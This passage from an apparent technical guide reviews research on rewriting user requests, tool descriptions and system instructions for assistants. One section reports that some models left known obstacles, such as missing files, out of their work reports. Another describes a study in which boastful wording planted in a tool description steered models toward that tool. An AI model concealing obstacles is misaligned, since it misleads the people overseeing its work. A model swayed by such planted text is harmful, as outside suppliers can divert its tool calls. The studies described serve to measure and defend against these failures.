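In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting on ordinary chatbot requests. They used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and selected English conversations of three or more turns in which the user had shown dissatisfaction. They analysed the five most common combinations of topic and purpose, which covered 4,927 conversations, mostly about software.

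In each conversation, they took the request just before the complaint. A rewriter model read that request and the earlier conversation, decided how much the request needed changing, listed its assumptions, and wrote a new version. An answering model replied to the new version, and gpt-4o then rated on a five-point scale whether the new exchange was better than the logged one.

When gpt-4o did both the rewriting and the answering, the answer to the rewritten request won 79.6% of the comparisons, lost 19.1% and tied the rest. The win rate ranged from 73.3% for writing tasks to 86.8% for questions about technology. Some losses occurred because the rewriter carried out the request instead of rewriting it. Others occurred when users were trying to get around safety rules.

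Four of the five models did better in longer conversations. For gpt-4o, the win rate was 78.3% in conversations of fewer than five turns and 83.0% in longer ones; for gpt-4o-mini, the rates were 68.2% and 81.2%. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to the additional information in longer histories about what the user wants. They conclude that early in a conversation, a model should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing. Another possible explanation is that long histories hurt the logged answers more than the new ones.

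Five authors also checked 100 of the rewrites, with at least two rating each. They judged that 74% strongly kept the user's intent, 21% kept it somewhat, and 5% largely lost it. Rewrites that only improved structure or cut words usually kept the intent. Rewrites of software requests tended to lose some of it when they made the request more specific or spelled out its goal. Most of the weaker rewrites were of writing requests, often because the rewriter had sanitized explicit content and changed what the user was asking for.

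The 5% may be too low, because the raters could compare the two texts but couldn't ask the users what they had wanted. They would probably have approved the rewrite about Tuesday's one-to-one, since it doesn't contradict anything in the employee's request. They found assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations and rated them very plausible in 65% of those, but plausible assumptions did not clearly lead to better answers.

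### How much of the 80% came from the rewriting?

Sarkar and colleagues chose these requests because the answers had disappointed someone. A model's answers to the same request vary, and users are more likely to complain about bad ones, so the next answer will tend to be better even if the request stays the same.

This effect can be large. If complaints picked out exactly the worst fifth of a model's possible answers to each request, a fresh answer from the same model to the unchanged request would beat the logged one 90% of the time. Real complaints are a much rougher signal, because some users are unhappy with a good answer or want something the model can't do. The true figure is therefore lower, but we can't tell by how much, because the paper reports no control in which the same model answers the original request again.

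A later experiment suggests that models can fix many problems just by trying again. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), models revised answers that users had criticized in real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the problems without seeing the criticism and 89% when it saw it. Revising an answer isn't the same as answering from scratch, and human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring of these cases. Even so, a study of rewriting requests needs to subtract the improvement that comes from trying again.

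The answering model had also changed. The logged answers came from whichever ChatGPT model the user had at the time, and the new ones came from the five models in the study. Sarkar and colleagues' results show how much this matters. The table gives the share of new answers that beat the logged answer.

| Request | llama-3-8B answers | gpt-4o answers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original wording | none reported | none reported |
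| llama-3-8B's rewrite | 36.5% | 58.9% |

Answers to the small model's rewrites beat the logged answers more often than not when gpt-4o writes them, but not when the small model does. Sarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that small models can rewrite well, but acknowledge that part of the gain comes from gpt-4o's strength as an answering model. The results don't include gpt-4o's answers to the original wording, which would show how large that part is. If gpt-4o beat the logged answer 50% of the time with the original wording, the rewrites added about 9 points. If it won 70% of the time, they lowered its win rate by about 11 points.

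The choice of rewriter seems to matter. With gpt-4o answering all the requests, the win rate was 58.9% for rewrites by llama-3-8B, 66.8% for those by Ministral-3B, another small model, and 79.6% for gpt-4o's own. Neither the selection of disappointing answers nor the answering model can easily explain this difference, but it could mean either that good rewrites help or that bad ones do harm. The judge also saw each answer next to the request that had produced it, so a clear rewrite and answer could win even if they misinterpreted what the user wanted.

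An experiment with four conditions would separate these effects. Researchers would give both the original and the rewritten request to an old and a new model, generate all the answers afresh, and judge each one against the original request. Comparing the two wordings on the same model would show the effect of the rewrite, and comparing the two models on the same wording would show the effect of the model. The sample should include requests whose answers had satisfied the user, because a rewriter in a live product will change those requests too and may make their answers worse.

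Jahani and colleagues made a similar comparison using prompts that people had written themselves. Some weeks after their experiment, they ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 and those written for DALL-E 3 on both models. The table shows the average gain in similarity over the DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
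| Written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

About half the total gain of 0.0164 came from the better model, and the rest came from how people adapted their prompts to it. The adapted prompts had no clear benefit on the old model. Researchers who changed the model and the prompts together would have measured the full gain and could have credited all of it to either change.

Sarkar and colleagues say a randomized A/B test is the ideal way to evaluate a rewriter in a live product, though they did not run one. *IterQR* (2025) describes such a test, which compared a commercial search service's performance with and without rewritten queries.

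### Asking a clarifying question

Assistants seldom ask clarifying questions on their own. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered directly when asked to answer one. Supplying relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. Wen and colleagues' research agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they generally stated an assumption and went ahead. In three of four conditions, these answers lost more quality than those from agents that noticed nothing, perhaps because the gaps that agents notice are more serious.

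Telling a model to ask when a request is unclear doesn't reliably work. In experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models with such prompts either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. The researchers instead trained models to decide when and what to ask.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as the assistant asked a simulated user more questions. A model trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Extra questions are probably a bigger drawback with real users, who can lose patience.

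Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, give a rule for deciding whether a question is worth asking:

*expected loss if the assistant acts now* − *expected loss if it acts after the reply* > *cost of asking*

If 80% of requests like the one about the two meetings with Dana refer to the next meeting on the calendar, and moving the wrong meeting takes 15 minutes to fix, acting without asking has an expected delay of 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes. A clear reply would bring that to zero, so the question is worth asking if it takes less than 3 minutes of the employee's time. If the assistant only drafts the change and shows it to her, a wrong guess might take 20 seconds to correct. The expected delay is then 4 seconds, which is less time than she would spend answering a question. The rule depends on a realistic estimate of the 80%, though, and an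 assistant that doesn't notice the second meeting will put it at 100%.

Asking users questions also affects how carefully they check the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half received an answer straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. In one task, someone had to arrange for a smart lock within a week, and one question was whether they would install it themselves. A faulty answer could match that preference but miss the deadline.

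The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the answers they received and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept errors in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. Because the answers they received were also tailored to their preferences, the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer.

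A team that judged its clarifying questions by user satisfaction could therefore miss a rise in uncaught errors. In the example, an employee who has just told the assistant she means Thursday's budget review may not notice that it moved the meeting to 4 p.m. the same day. The assistant can reduce that risk by showing the meeting and its new date and time before it sends the invitations.

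## Rewriting tool descriptions

A clear request still fails if the assistant runs the wrong tool, such as when a question about Dana's manager goes to PeopleSearch instead of GetUserManager. The team can fix this kind of error for all users by rewriting the tools' descriptions.

### How a model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common schemes for connecting tools to a model, in which the model is given only each tool's name, description and list of arguments, not its code. The model compares the request with the descriptions, writes the name of a tool, and supplies a value for each argument the tool needs. Ordinary software then runs the call and returns the result.

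A model can choose the right tool and still fill in the arguments badly. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, give the example of a tool that looks up the year a scientific work came out. Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, a model passed "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, which names the law, not a publication. When the description specified the full title, the model passed *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and the call was correct.

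Models choose the wrong tool most easily when two descriptions overlap, a failure that Zhou and colleagues call a collision. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists wrong tools and wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. Collisions become more likely when a team combines tools from several suppliers. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, and reports that 73% had repeated tool names. In a controlled test of altered descriptions, inaccuracies and flawed explanations of the tool's function had the largest effects on which tool a model chose.

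The number of tool descriptions the model chooses among depends on how the assistant gets its tools. With a fixed pool, the model receives the same short list every time, like the nine skills of Microsoft's group-chat assistant. With a retrieved pool, a search program first compares the request with hundreds or thousands of descriptions and passes a shortlist to the model. A description in a retrieved pool therefore has to match the request well enough to reach the shortlist and then distinguish its tool from the others on it.

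Limiting which tools are loaded into a model's context can improve accuracy, even without editing their descriptions. Anthropic found that 58 tools from five services took up about 55,000 tokens before a conversation began. When Claude Opus 4.5 could search for tools instead of having them all loaded at the start, its accuracy on Anthropic's tests with large tool collections rose from 79.5% to 88.1%.

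### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose 10 queries in a test belong to GetUserManager. The planner sends 8 of them there, along with 4 that belong to other skills. GetUserManager then has 8 true positives, 4 false positives and 2 false negatives (the queries the planner should have sent there but didn't).

*precision* = 8 / (8 + 4) = 67%

*recall* = 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%

*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 73%

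F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A team could push recall to 100% by describing GetUserManager as the tool for every question about a person. But if the skill then received 15 wrong queries, its precision would drop to 40% and its F1 to 57%. The skills that should have received those queries would score worse too, since a misrouted query is a false positive for one skill and a false negative for another.

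### A rewrite guided by routing errors

Zhou and colleagues built a program that writes a skill's description in four steps:

1. A language model receives the skill's name and drafts a description.
2. The planner routes a set of labelled training queries using that draft.
3. The language model receives the draft with up to five false positives, up to five false negatives, and a similar number of correctly routed queries. It looks for a pattern in the errors and revises the description.
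4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 up to ten times, or until the skill's F1 on the training queries reaches 90%. It keeps the description with the best training score.

They also tried a single rewrite, in which the language model sees all the errors at once and revises the draft once.

Product and engineering experts created 372 synthetic test queries, separate from the training queries. With nine hand-tuned descriptions, the assistant's F1 on these queries was 79.4%. When the researchers replaced one description at a time with an automatic one, the average F1 was 79.2% for both the loop and the single rewrite, and 78.4% for the first drafts. One scientist took 120 minutes to tune one skill's description by hand, while the program took 3.8 minutes, which is about 32 times faster. But this is a single timing, and the researchers don't say whether the 3.8 minutes include preparing the labelled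 queries.

The gains were larger on ToolBench, the public collection of about 16,000 tools, where the original descriptions are brief notes for developers, such as "Search Book by its name". In a retrieved pool with shortlists of 20, the loop raised average F1 from 70.6% to 75.1%. A single rewrite gained 4.45 points, compared with 4.65 for up to ten rounds and 5.07 for up to thirty. Showing the language model only false positives, or only false negatives, changed the gain by no more than 0.1 points. Rewriting a tool's description together with that of the tool most often confused with it produced no measurable further gain.

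### Interpreting the tie with hand-tuned text

Each production score covers the whole assistant, with eight of the nine hand-tuned descriptions still in place, which dilutes the effect of the new description. The paper doesn't specify how it combines the skills' scores. If it takes a plain average of nine F1 scores, a 9-point loss on one skill lowers the overall score by 1 point, as long as the other skills stay the same. An average loss of 0.2 points in the overall score would then mean an average loss of about 1.8 points on the rewritten skill.

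Repeated runs of the program varied by 0.78 points on average, which would correspond to about 7 points on a single skill. The hand-tuned baseline ran only once, so if that run scored unusually high or low, all nine comparisons are off by the same amount. The tie is good evidence that automatic text does no great harm, but individual skills could still have gotten moderately worse or better. Zhou and colleagues also never ran the assistant with all nine automatic descriptions together. If the individual losses added up, the total would be about 1.8 points.

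The production test provides little evidence about learning from errors, because for seven of the nine skills the first draft already scored at least 90% on the training queries and the program stopped before rewriting anything. More surprisingly, a language model given only a skill's name wrote drafts that brought the assistant within a point of its score with hand-tuned descriptions.

In one run with a smaller training set, the automatic description of GetUserManager lowered the assistant's F1 by 13 points, to 66.7%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to random variation in the production system, since the skill was stable in three runs with more training data. But if the assistant's F1 is a plain average across skills, even a complete failure of one skill couldn't lower it that much. In that case, either something else went wrong during the run, or the new description also took queries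 away from other skills. A team that checked only GetUserManager's own queries would miss most of the damage to other skills.

### Did the training gains carry over?

ToolBench provides the better test of whether gains carry over to new queries. Each tool had 20 training queries that should go to it and 20 that shouldn't, plus up to 100 held-out queries. Among the 48 tools in the retrieved pool that the program could work on, those that gained most in training also tended to gain most on new queries, with a rank correlation of 0.66 (1 would mean identical rankings).

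However, a rank correlation doesn't show how much of each tool's training gain carried over to new queries. If every tool kept a quarter of its gain, the correlation would still be 1. Zhou and colleagues also report that only 2 of the 48 tools overfitted, but they count a tool as overfitted only if it gained more than 20 points in training and less than 5 on new queries. A tool that gained 19 points in training and none on new queries wouldn't count. The average gain of 4.5 points on the held-out queries is better evidence. Its main weakness is that the correct answers come from logs of a language model's tool calls, which nobody checked one by one.

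The tools with the lowest starting scores improved the most. The 33 tools with a training F1 below 65% gained 6.3 points on held-out queries, while the other 15 gained 0.6. The researchers sorted the tools by their scores on one set of queries and measured the gains on another, so the larger gain isn't just a rebound from unlucky scores. A team with hundreds of tools could use the same inexpensive measurement to decide which descriptions to rewrite first.

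Tool descriptions tuned for a fixed pool carried over poorly to a retrieved one. On ToolBench, the fixed pools contained 3 to 15 tools per query, and rewriting the descriptions raised F1 from 90.6% to 91.5%. In the retrieved pool, those descriptions produced gains of 0.4 to 1.0 points, depending on the search settings, while descriptions tuned in that pool produced gains of 3.7 to 4.5 points.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 4.5 points are an average over 48 tools and the 1.0 is an average over 100. If the other 52 tools gained nothing, the average gain over all 100 was 2.2 points, not 4.5. On that assumption, the fixed-pool descriptions kept a little under half of the gain with the best search settings and about a quarter with the worst. The loss makes sense, because a description can beat a few known rivals without containing the words that a search program looks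 for. Language models' first drafts also did differently in the two kinds of pool, scoring about a point worse than the developers' notes in fixed pools and 1.5 to 2.1 points better in the retrieved pool.

### Two skills that gained about 30 points in training

The loop rewrote the descriptions of two production skills. IntKnowledge searches internal company information, and WorkbackPlan writes project plans. The training scores below measure each skill alone, while the test scores measure the whole assistant.

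| | IntKnowledge | WorkbackPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Training F1, first draft | 58.1% | 66.7% |
| Training F1, best rewrite | 88.9% | 94.7% |
| Test F1, first draft | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| Test F1, loop | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| Test F1, single rewrite | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| Test F1, hand-tuned | 79.4% | 79.4% |

Zhou and colleagues write that neither skill beat the hand-tuned baseline on the test queries, but this doesn't match their results table. The loop's descriptions scored 1.6 and 0.3 points above the baseline, and the single rewrites also scored above it. The 0.3-point lead is well within the noise, so it is a tie rather than a failure. They also cite three repeat runs as confirmation, but those runs used a different set of queries and compared the assistant with a version that had the skill switched off. They warn in an appendix that such scores aren't directly comparable.

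The training gains may also have carried over to the test. If IntKnowledge's 30.8-point gain had carried over fully, it would have raised a plain average of nine skills by 3.4 points. The assistant's test score rose by 3.9 points between IntKnowledge's first draft and its final description. For WorkbackPlan, full carry-over would have added 3.1 points, and the score rose by 1.4. With this much noise, the figures are consistent with anything from partial to full carry-over.

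IntKnowledge, like PeopleSearch, returns some information about people, and WorkbackPlan's plans look like StatusReport's output. When two skills can both properly answer a query, no description can determine which one should get it. A rewritten description can then match the training labels without providing a rule that works on new queries. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that a low starting score, followed by a large gap between training and validation gains, is a sign that the skills' scopes overlap and that the team should change the skills instead of their descriptions.

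The reasoning is plausible, but two doubtful cases are weak evidence for it. A rewrite based on few examples can produce the same gap even if the skills' scopes are distinct, and an appendix to the paper attributes the gap for these skills to small training sets. On ToolBench, low starting scores went with larger held-out gains. A team that sees a large gap between the same skill's F1 scores on the two sets has a reason to read the misrouted queries. It can then ask two colleagues to label independently which skill should handle each query. If they often disagree, the team should merge the skills or agree on a rule for dividing the work before returning to the wording.

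### Telling the model when not to use a tool

If the scopes are distinct, the description can state where one ends. Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *JTPRO*, built an optimizer that edits tool descriptions and standing instructions together. One of its collections contained two search tools, and it changed the description of the first like this:

| | Description of `search` |
|---|---|
| Before | "Perform Google search and get results." |
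| After | Names the tool's controls for locale, country and date, then adds: "NOT for general web article or paper discovery, prefer web_search for generic queries." |

The old text fit almost any search. The new text describes what is special about this tool, rules out the common case, and names the alternative. The optimizer also changed the other description to mark web_search as the preferred tool for general searches.

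If a tool's description names another tool, such as web_search, and the team later renames or removes that tool, the description will direct queries to a tool that no longer exists. In a retrieved pool, the description can also point to an unavailable tool whenever the search program leaves web_search off the shortlist.

In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the documentation in 14 public tool collections and found conditions or restrictions on calling a tool in only two. They then added or removed one type of information at a time in the tool documentation for an office assistant running on GPT-4o. Adding restrictions raised the share of tasks completed by 0.75 to 11.25 percentage points in the three areas they describe in detail.

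Most other types of information had mixed effects. Marking which arguments are required helped with data analysis and hurt with email. Removing the labels for optional arguments hurt GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success by 7.5 points. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but they are a reason to test a description with the model that will use it.

A rewritten restriction can also be wrong. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write descriptions from a tool's existing documentation, without running the tool. For a service that rates how walkable a place is, the model replaced "Get Walk Score" with a much fuller description that included a warning not to use the tool for live traffic or historical trends. It also corrected a note on output formats that someone had copied from a film database. But the researchers acknowledge that the model may sometimes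 add limits that the server doesn't enforce, and they couldn't measure how often. Such a limit could stop an assistant from making a valid call, so a team should try a few calls at the edges of any new restriction before adopting it.

### Gains depend on the starting text

The studies differ in what they rewrote and how they tested it, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

Guo and colleagues use the most demanding held-out design, testing their model on tools it had never seen. Lu and colleagues use a loop called DocsChisel, which diagnoses failed tasks and then adds, removes or rewrites parts of a tool description. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) describes how the company used Claude to revise its internal tools for the messaging service Slack and the project tracker Asana.

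| Study | Starting descriptions | Held-out test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, production | Hand-tuned for a live product | 372 synthetic queries, same skills | F1 79.4% → 79.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, ToolBench | Brief notes for developers | Up to 100 new queries per tool, same tools | F1 70.6% → 75.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Written for human developers | 764 queries involving 4,585 new tools | Multi-step success 33.5% → 44.6%; single-step 59.2% → 60.7% |
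| Lu and colleagues | Taken from two public benchmarks | 829 new queries, same 74 tools | Task success up 96% in relative terms |
| Ghoshal and colleagues, GPT-5 | Synthetic catalogue of 124 business tools | 404 new queries, same tools | Fully correct calls 70.5% → 85.2% |
| Anthropic | Written by its own researchers or by Claude | New tasks from its own workspace | Improvement, with no figures in the text |

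Rewriting tool descriptions produced clear gains when the originals were poor or written for people, but none when a team had already tuned them for the model. Anthropic's improvement on expert-written tools seems to be an exception, but Claude revised the tools' code as well as their descriptions, so the effect of better wording alone is unknown.

Simple methods achieved much of the gain. In Guo and colleagues' test, a language model with no special training rewrote the descriptions using general guidelines for writing documentation, which raised multi-step success from 33.5% to 41.5%. On single-step queries, its descriptions did slightly better than the trained model's, with 61.6% success. Success in real use would probably be lower, because the test replaced the agent's call with the correct one after every step, which kept early mistakes from affecting later steps.

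The trained model's descriptions also helped with tools from a different benchmark. The success rate rose from 49.5% to 74.9% on film-database queries and from 34.9% to 49.3% on Spotify queries. This suggests that some good ways of writing descriptions, such as giving the valid range of each argument, work across many kinds of tool.

Lu and colleagues' 96% is harder to interpret because it is an average of relative gains, and the paper gives the starting scores only in charts. A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both relative gains of 100%. Averaging relative gains also gives a lot of weight to areas where the assistant started out badly. In data analysis, the final success rate was only 56%.

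DocsChisel checks for regressions, meaning queries that the assistant answered correctly with the old description but gets wrong with the new one. After each rewrite, the program reruns the tuning queries and collects any regressions, which a language model turns into lessons for the next rewrite. Regressions don't disqualify the current rewrite, however. A new description remains a candidate if it does at least as well as the original on the validation queries, so it can cause three new failures as long as it fixes three old ones. The validation set has 207 queries for 74 tools, or roughly three per tool, though a query that needs several tools counts for each of them. With so few queries per tool, the best of five rewrites will often score highest by luck.

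Lu and colleagues' results also seem to contradict the finding that one rewrite is enough. In data analysis, the success rate was about 31% after one round of DocsChisel and 56% after five. But when the researchers turned off the memory that carries lessons from one round to the next, five rounds reached only about 32%. Repeating the rewrite without that memory added little, much as on ToolBench. The results may also differ because Zhou and colleagues scored only the choice of tool, while DocsChisel had to get whole tasks right. Once a rewrite fixes the choice of tool, errors in the arguments can become visible, and the next round can work on them.

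The quality of the rewriter mattered at least as much as the number of rounds. The same GPT-4o assistant succeeded on 21% of tasks when GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions, 36% when GLM-5 did, and 56% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

Ghoshal and colleagues' 14.6-point gain can't come entirely from tool descriptions, because JTPRO also edits the standing instructions. GEPA, which edited only the standing instructions in this experiment, reached 80.7% on the same queries. If the two methods are otherwise equally good, the new descriptions account for at most about 4.5 points. GPT-5 already chose the right tool about 94% of the time, and most of the improvement came from filling in arguments correctly.

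On another collection, with 500 tools and 121 test queries, GEPA raised GPT-5's score from 62.7% to 66.1%, and JTPRO raised it to 74.4%. GPT-5 initially chose the right tool only 73% of the time on this collection, so clearer descriptions could fix more errors. Even so, JTPRO changed only 55 of the 500 descriptions. About half of those edits explained the format of an argument, and only five explained when not to use a tool.

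Sample calls in a tool's definition can also clarify its arguments, for instance by showing that dates are written as 2024-11-06 and that only urgent tickets need a contact number. Anthropic reports that adding sample calls raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in its internal tests.

### Wording that attracts calls without earning them

A description can also get a tool called more often without giving the model any useful information. Faghih and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool and added a sentence to one copy's description, saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of tests and the original in 10.5%. Describing a tool as "actively maintained" had a similar effect on GPT-4.1 but a much weaker one on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Neither change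 improved the answers. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly in 78.9% of tests with the added sentence and 81.0% without it.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to influence. A supplier could still use such a sentence to draw calls away from competitors' tools, so a team should read the descriptions of outside tools before connecting them.

A team can also bias the model toward one of its own tools by accident. If it tests a new description only on queries that the tool should handle, boastful text will look like an improvement, because it raises recall and the test cannot show false positives. Some of JTPRO's edits label a tool "PREFERRED", which may work partly by making the model favour that tool in general. A team can check for this by including many queries that belong to similar tools and comparing every tool's scores before and after the change.

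The order of the tools also matters. When two copies of a tool had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders. A team that moves a tool up the list while rewriting its description could easily mistake the effect of the new position for an effect of the new wording.

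## Revising the standing instructions, by hand and by search

A tool description mostly affects queries that involve that tool or one like it. The standing instructions accompany every query, so a sentence meant to fix calendar questions can also change how the assistant answers questions about travel policy. A team can revise these instructions by hand or with a prompt optimizer, and in either case it measures the effect of each proposed change.

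### Revising by hand

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, describes a loop of four phases: define what counts as a good answer, test the prompt, diagnose the failures and fix them. For standing instructions, a team can carry it out like this:

1. Save the current wording and the model's version, and score them on the development set.
2. Read each wrong answer, write a sentence about what went wrong, and group the failures by cause.
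3. Pick the largest group that a change of text could fix, and make one change aimed at it.
4. Rerun every query in the set, including those the assistant already answered correctly.
5. List the queries that the change fixed and those it broke, then keep, narrow or undo the change.
6. Go back to step 2 until the remaining groups are too small to justify a rule. Then score the old and new wordings on the held-out set.

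Suppose the workplace assistant's team finds that five of its 36 real errors involve meeting times in the wrong time zone (these results are invented). The team adds the sentence "Give all times in the user's time zone." On the rerun, those five answers are correct, but two previously correct answers are now wrong because the employees had asked what time a meeting starts in London. The number of correct answers rises from 124 to 127 out of 160. If the team had rerun only the failures, it would have missed the two regressions. The team can now add an exception for users who name another place.

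Making one change at a time takes patience, but it prevents a good edit from hiding a bad one. If a team adds two rules at once, and one fixes eight answers while the other breaks six, the score rises by only two and the revision looks barely worthwhile.

Commey recommends a test set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to rerun after every change. A set of 50 can miss rare problems. If an edit breaks 2% of queries, a random set of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

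### Generic rules that helped one task and hurt another

Many teams add general advice to a prompt, assuming it can't do harm. Commey tested this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models from 2024, on three tasks of 30 cases each. In the extraction task, the model had to return details, such as those on an invoice, as raw JSON. In the document task, it had to answer questions from supplied passages and cite them. The third task tested whether it followed instructions about format and refused requests when it should.

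Each model ran with five prompts:

- A: a prompt for the specific task, with minimal standing instructions
- B: the same, plus a short text about following instructions
- C: prompt A, plus generic rules at the end of the user's request
- D: prompt A, plus a full set of improved standing instructions
- E: prompt A, plus general guidance that explicitly preserved the task's rules on format and sources

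A case passed only if the answer met all its automatic checks. The table shows how many cases passed.

| Model and task | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction (30) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, documents (30) | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions (30) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| **Llama, total (90)** | **39** | **39** | **44** | **68** | **69** |
| Qwen, extraction (30) | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
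| Qwen, documents (30) | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions (30) | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| **Qwen, total (90)** | **50** | **48** | **48** | **65** | **69** |

The generic rules in prompt C raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 and lowered its document score from 26 to 9. Its total hardly changed, so a team looking only at the total would have concluded that the rules did almost nothing. Prompt D is more dangerous because it raised Qwen's total by 15 cases while 10 fewer document cases passed. If a team's assistant mainly answers questions from a staff handbook, prompt D would have made the product worse while raising its overall score.

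Both drops in Qwen's document score are too large to be plausibly due to chance, although some of the 30 cases are variations on a template and so provide less evidence than 30 separate questions would. Llama's drop from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. The large extraction gains are weak evidence about generic advice, because the minimal prompt often produced JSON wrapped in formatting marks or explanations, and one clear sentence about the format might have fixed most of that.

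The document checks looked only for a citation marker and expected words, so they could fail a correct answer that lacked the marker or pass an answer that cited a passage that didn't support it. Larger, newer models may also handle extra rules better. The experiment is a good reason to score each kind of query separately after every edit, but it can't show how often generic rules do harm.

### An instruction that made Codex report obstacles

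OpenAI recently added instructions to a live product to reduce an unwanted behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's finding that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. For example, a model might report on a task without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added to Codex, the company's programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

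This kind of error is promising to fix with an instruction, because the model already has the information and an instruction can make clear that a proper report includes it. But the added text is part of Codex, so a team that builds its own assistant on GPT-6.2 shouldn't count on the same benefit. The team can write a similar instruction and test it on a mix of tasks, some with a deliberately missing file and some without problems. The tasks without problems would show whether the assistant has started to report obstacles that don't exist. Even a substantial reduction leaves some omissions, so the team still needs to compare the assistant's reports with its logs.

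### How prompt optimizers work

A prompt optimizer automatically proposes and scores candidate prompts. The best-known methods date from 2022 to 2025 and are still in use, but the scores their inventors reported are now mostly of historical interest because they come from older models. Researchers usually measure the computation a method needs by counting rollouts. A rollout is roughly one run of the assistant on one query with a candidate prompt.

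#### Generate and select

The simplest method is APE, short for Automatic Prompt Engineer, from 2022. A language model sees a few queries with correct answers and writes an instruction that could have produced those answers. The optimizer repeats this with other examples, scores every instruction, and keeps the best. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, uses a bare version of it:

```
best_prompt = none
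best_score  = minus infinity
V = n queries drawn at random from the validation set

repeat I times:
    E = k solved examples drawn at random from the development set
    P = a new prompt that a language model writes after reading E
    s = average score of the assistant on V when it uses P
    if s > best_score:
        best_prompt = P
        best_score  = s

return best_prompt
```

Each round takes one call to write the prompt and *n* runs to score it, one for each validation query, so *I* rounds take (*n* + 1) × *I* rollouts. With 50 validation queries and 20 rounds, that comes to 1,020 rollouts, 1,000 of which are for scoring.

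The procedure doesn't involve examining wrong answers. It also doesn't score the team's current prompt, so it can return a worse one. A team can fix this by using its current prompt and that prompt's score as the starting values in the first two lines. This is worthwhile because about half of the optimized prompts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did worse than the original. A worse candidate can still beat the current prompt on *V* by luck.

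#### Rewriting from written critiques

ProTeGi, from 2023, starts with a prompt and a batch of queries that a model answers incorrectly with that prompt. A language model writes a critique of the prompt, and a second call edits the prompt to address the critique. ProTeGi makes several such edits, keeps the few best prompts, and repeats the process with each. The paper calls the critique a "gradient", by analogy with the numerical signal used to determine which way to adjust a neural network's weights during training.

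TextGrad, from 2024, extends the idea to systems with several steps. Suppose one model call writes a search query and another writes an answer from the results. TextGrad uses a critique of the final answer to critique the search query, and revises each step's prompt separately.

*TextResNet* (2026) includes the prompt that one such optimizer gives to the model that rewrites the instructions. The model receives a batch of failures, with each step's input and what the step should have done. It must look for patterns across the batch, which is meant to discourage it from writing a separate rule for each failure. It must also make the new prompt "stricter than the original". Ten rounds could therefore add ten layers of strictness, and that requirement doesn't encourage the model to remove rules that have stopped being useful.

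#### Searching over instructions and examples

Some prompts include a few solved examples for the assistant to imitate. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) distinguishes methods that search for good examples from those that have a second model give written feedback. MIPROv2 (2024) searches for examples and instructions together. It runs the assistant on development queries and saves successful runs as possible examples, and a language model writes several possible instructions.

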